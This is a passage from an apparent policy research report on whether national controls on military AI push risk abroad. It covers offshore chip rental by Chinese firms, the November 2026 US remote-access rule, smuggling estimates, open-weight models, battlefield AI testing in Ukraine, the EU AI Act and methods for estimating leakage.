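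The reports differ on which chips the companies used. Jacobs lists chips related to Nvidia's powerful H100 and A100, whereas Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions the weaker H20. Both place the training in Southeast Asia, but if the companies used the more powerful chips, they recovered more of what the controls took away.

#### How much would have moved anyway

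Some of this computing would have gone abroad even without the controls, because companies with customers and AI teams abroad need data centres there. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, ByteDance planned in 2026 to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion. It wanted them for research outside China and for its customers around the world. About a quarter of its revenue comes from abroad, and it has AI teams in Singapore and the United States.

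ByteDance began renting H100 servers in Malaysia in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction, so that restriction cannot explain the first rentals. The earlier controls of October 2022 might explain them.

Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) explains that Chinese companies trained models in foreign data centres and ran them in China. The practice was common enough that people in the Chinese data centre business had a phrase for it, "train abroad, run at home". In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data centre capacity grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. That total includes customers from other countries, so it overstates Chinese use.

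Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had tried to access restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. This is the evidence on rented computing that comes closest to military AI, but the connection is weak because an entity with links to the state may have none to the military.

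Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) projects that China will own computing power equal to less than 5 percent of the American total in 2026, so renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's supply by more than 60 percent.

Smuggling also gets around the controls, by bringing the chips to China instead of sending the work abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

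#### The American rule of November 2026

The United States tried to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other places more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. ByteDance's planned cluster of B200 chips in Malaysia would have 48 times that much even if a B200 were no more powerful than an H100. Data centres that share their work count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote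 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers training a model on behalf of a company from one of the listed places.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a greater risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from that requirement if they report their shipments. Data centres that only run recommendation software for shops or social media do not need a licence to serve Chinese customers.

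The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January, but it has not become law.

Washington had to extend its control to foreign companies' data centres to stop the arbitrage, and that extension may produce the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues describe. A Malaysian provider that wants Chinese customers now has a reason to buy chips that American law does not cover.

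Providers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese developers' response after that will be better evidence of displacement than Johor's growth. They might rent fewer chips, use more Chinese ones or rely more on smugglers. If their use of foreign computing hardly changes, the reason could be that providers obtained licences or that enforcement was weak.

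The case also shows that a company can keep its engineers in one country and its computers in another, so a domestic control that applied only to data centres on a state's territory would be easy to avoid. It would be harder to avoid a rule that applied to the developer wherever it trained its models, or to everyone who sold in the state's market.

### Copied and openly released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download and modify the model, and no government can recall the copies. A strict law in one country could therefore lead users elsewhere to adopt an unrestricted foreign model.

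Chinese open models have spread quickly, but mostly for reasons other than domestic controls. *Surrounding American AI from the South* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that the American share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, fell from 60 to 16 percent in four years, and attributes this to cheap Chinese alternatives. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a think tank in Jakarta, said that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one". Size is also a factor, since DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 31 billion in Google's open model Gemma 4.

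American companies kept their largest models closed mostly by choice, and most users who want a large model with published weights have already gone to a Chinese one. A future US law against publishing the weights of large models would therefore displace few users at first. It might have a larger effect later if American companies would otherwise have started publishing them again.

Copying a model can similarly weaken a supplier's restrictions. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and of training on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If the first accusation is correct, Anthropic's terms of use do not bind whoever uses the copy, which could include a foreign army. But Moonshot would have had the same reason to copy the model if Anthropic had placed no limits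 on military use, so those limits would not have caused the copying.

### Testing in Ukraine and the spread of what armies learn

A country at war can offer developers real targets, real jamming and few delays. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) call Ukraine the clearest case of a smaller war serving as a laboratory for military AI. They study every conflict except direct wars between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a weaker state.

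Russia and Ukraine have both developed targeting software, drone autonomy and ways to resist jamming. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and marks about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues found that the war had cut development times from years to months, although neither side had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

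The war itself explains this activity. Domestic controls would have displaced the risk only if a developer wanted to test at home, met a legal obstacle and went to Ukraine instead. This could happen, since Ukraine has invited foreign arms companies to test their products at the front since 2025. But a company may accept simply because no test range is as realistic, and only its internal plans or a rejected permit could show that it went because of a rule at home.

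#### How a smaller war can affect great powers

Technology used in a war zone may spread to other countries, whatever brought it there. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and components. By one estimate, about four fifths of the most important electronics in Russia's drones come from China. A Russian drone factory is due to receive as many as 12,000 North Korean workers. Iran has used lessons from its drones in Ukraine to improve weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

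These exchanges could then increase the rivalry between great powers, as each sees what the new weapons can do and tries to match them. Kempkey and colleagues represent the effect on the danger of war as a product:

chance of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars don't change the risk of a great-power war. If, for illustration, great powers had one serious crisis per decade and each crisis had a 2 percent chance of becoming a war, an effect of 1.2 would raise the risk from 2 to 2.4 percent per decade.

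Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate that number. They say how confident they are about the direction of a change, but not how large it is. They are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They find it plausible that this makes a great-power war more likely, but the increase may be modest. Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour the defender can make war less attractive. Much of the new spending on autonomous systems may also have little to do with any particular battlefield demonstration.

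Evidence on criminal groups from Kempkey and colleagues shows that the spread from Ukraine is easy to overstate. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Reports later claimed that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. But the jump to 107 came before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so training in that war cannot explain it. Kempkey and colleagues add that such groups have so far gained human skill, not AI.

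Risks that a state's controls push abroad could return to that state. If a ban led a company to test a system in a war zone, and a rival captured and copied it, the ban would have raised the risk at home too. An estimate that counted only accidents at the new test site would leave out this added risk.

### European defence companies and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a purely military developer little reason to leave, because military use is exempt. A company that also sells to civilians would gain little from moving, because the Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU wherever their developer is based. If it moved to London, for example, it would still have to comply to sell to police forces in the EU. It would escape the rules only for products sold elsewhere, and the Act places few demands on those even if the company stays.

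Besliu describes companies with both civilian and military customers that have stayed in Europe and accept EU defence money. Two of them, the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the Spanish company Indra, also develop dual-use AI. Hensoldt takes part in an €18 million project on military AI that must work with little data, and Indra leads a €13.5 million project to automate the response to cyberattacks on military networks.

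Evidence about companies that stayed does not show how many left. Besliu's article names no defence AI company that relocated because of the Act, but this is weak evidence that none did, because the article is about military systems that enter civilian life. The high-risk duties, which would give a dual-use company its main reason to move, do not apply until December 2027.

A company's public complaint about the Act would be weak evidence of displacement, since businesses also threaten to leave when they want to change a law. A board paper or investor filing would be stronger evidence if it gave the Act as the reason for moving a particular project and was written before the company had any need to defend the decision. Researchers would also need to check whether similar companies were leaving Britain or other countries outside the EU at the same rate. If they were, investors or customers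 would be a more likely cause than the Act.

### What a credible leakage estimate would need

Economists have faced this problem in climate policy. When a country makes its polluters pay and emissions rise abroad as a result, they call it carbon leakage. Some economists simulate world trade with and without the policy, and many of these simulations yield leakage of about 5 to 20 percent. Others wait until the policy is in force, then compare trade or investment in industries that pay for their emissions with trade or investment in similar industries that do not.

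Both methods need a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, but an AI weapons test can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. Researchers would therefore do better to start with a single activity, such as test flights of armed drones, than with "military AI risk" as a whole. They would also need records of where that activity took place before the control, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline from news reports years later.

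Suppose a country bans armed test flights, ending 100 flights a year. Flights in a neighbouring country then rise from 50 to 130, while flights in a third country, similar to the neighbour but closed to the affected companies, rise from 50 to 80. If the neighbour would otherwise have seen the same growth as the third country, the ban caused 80 − 30 = 50 of the neighbour's additional flights, and the leakage rate is 50/100 = 0.5. If a flight in the neighbouring country is twice as likely to injure someone as a flight in the country with the ban, the leakage rate measured in injuries is 1, and the ban has not reduced injuries overall.

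The calculation also has to include any fall in risk abroad, for example if a manufacturer applies the stricter standard everywhere because one procedure is cheaper than two.

Secrecy makes leakage harder to measure for military AI than for carbon. Epoch AI estimated the size of a hidden trade by starting from indictments and press investigations and adding an estimate of what those had missed. The top of its published range is more than five times the bottom. If researchers were equally unsure how many flights the ban had moved to the neighbouring country, they might estimate between 20 and 110. The leakage rate would then be between 0.2 and 1.1, so they could not tell whether the ban had reduced the total number of flights.
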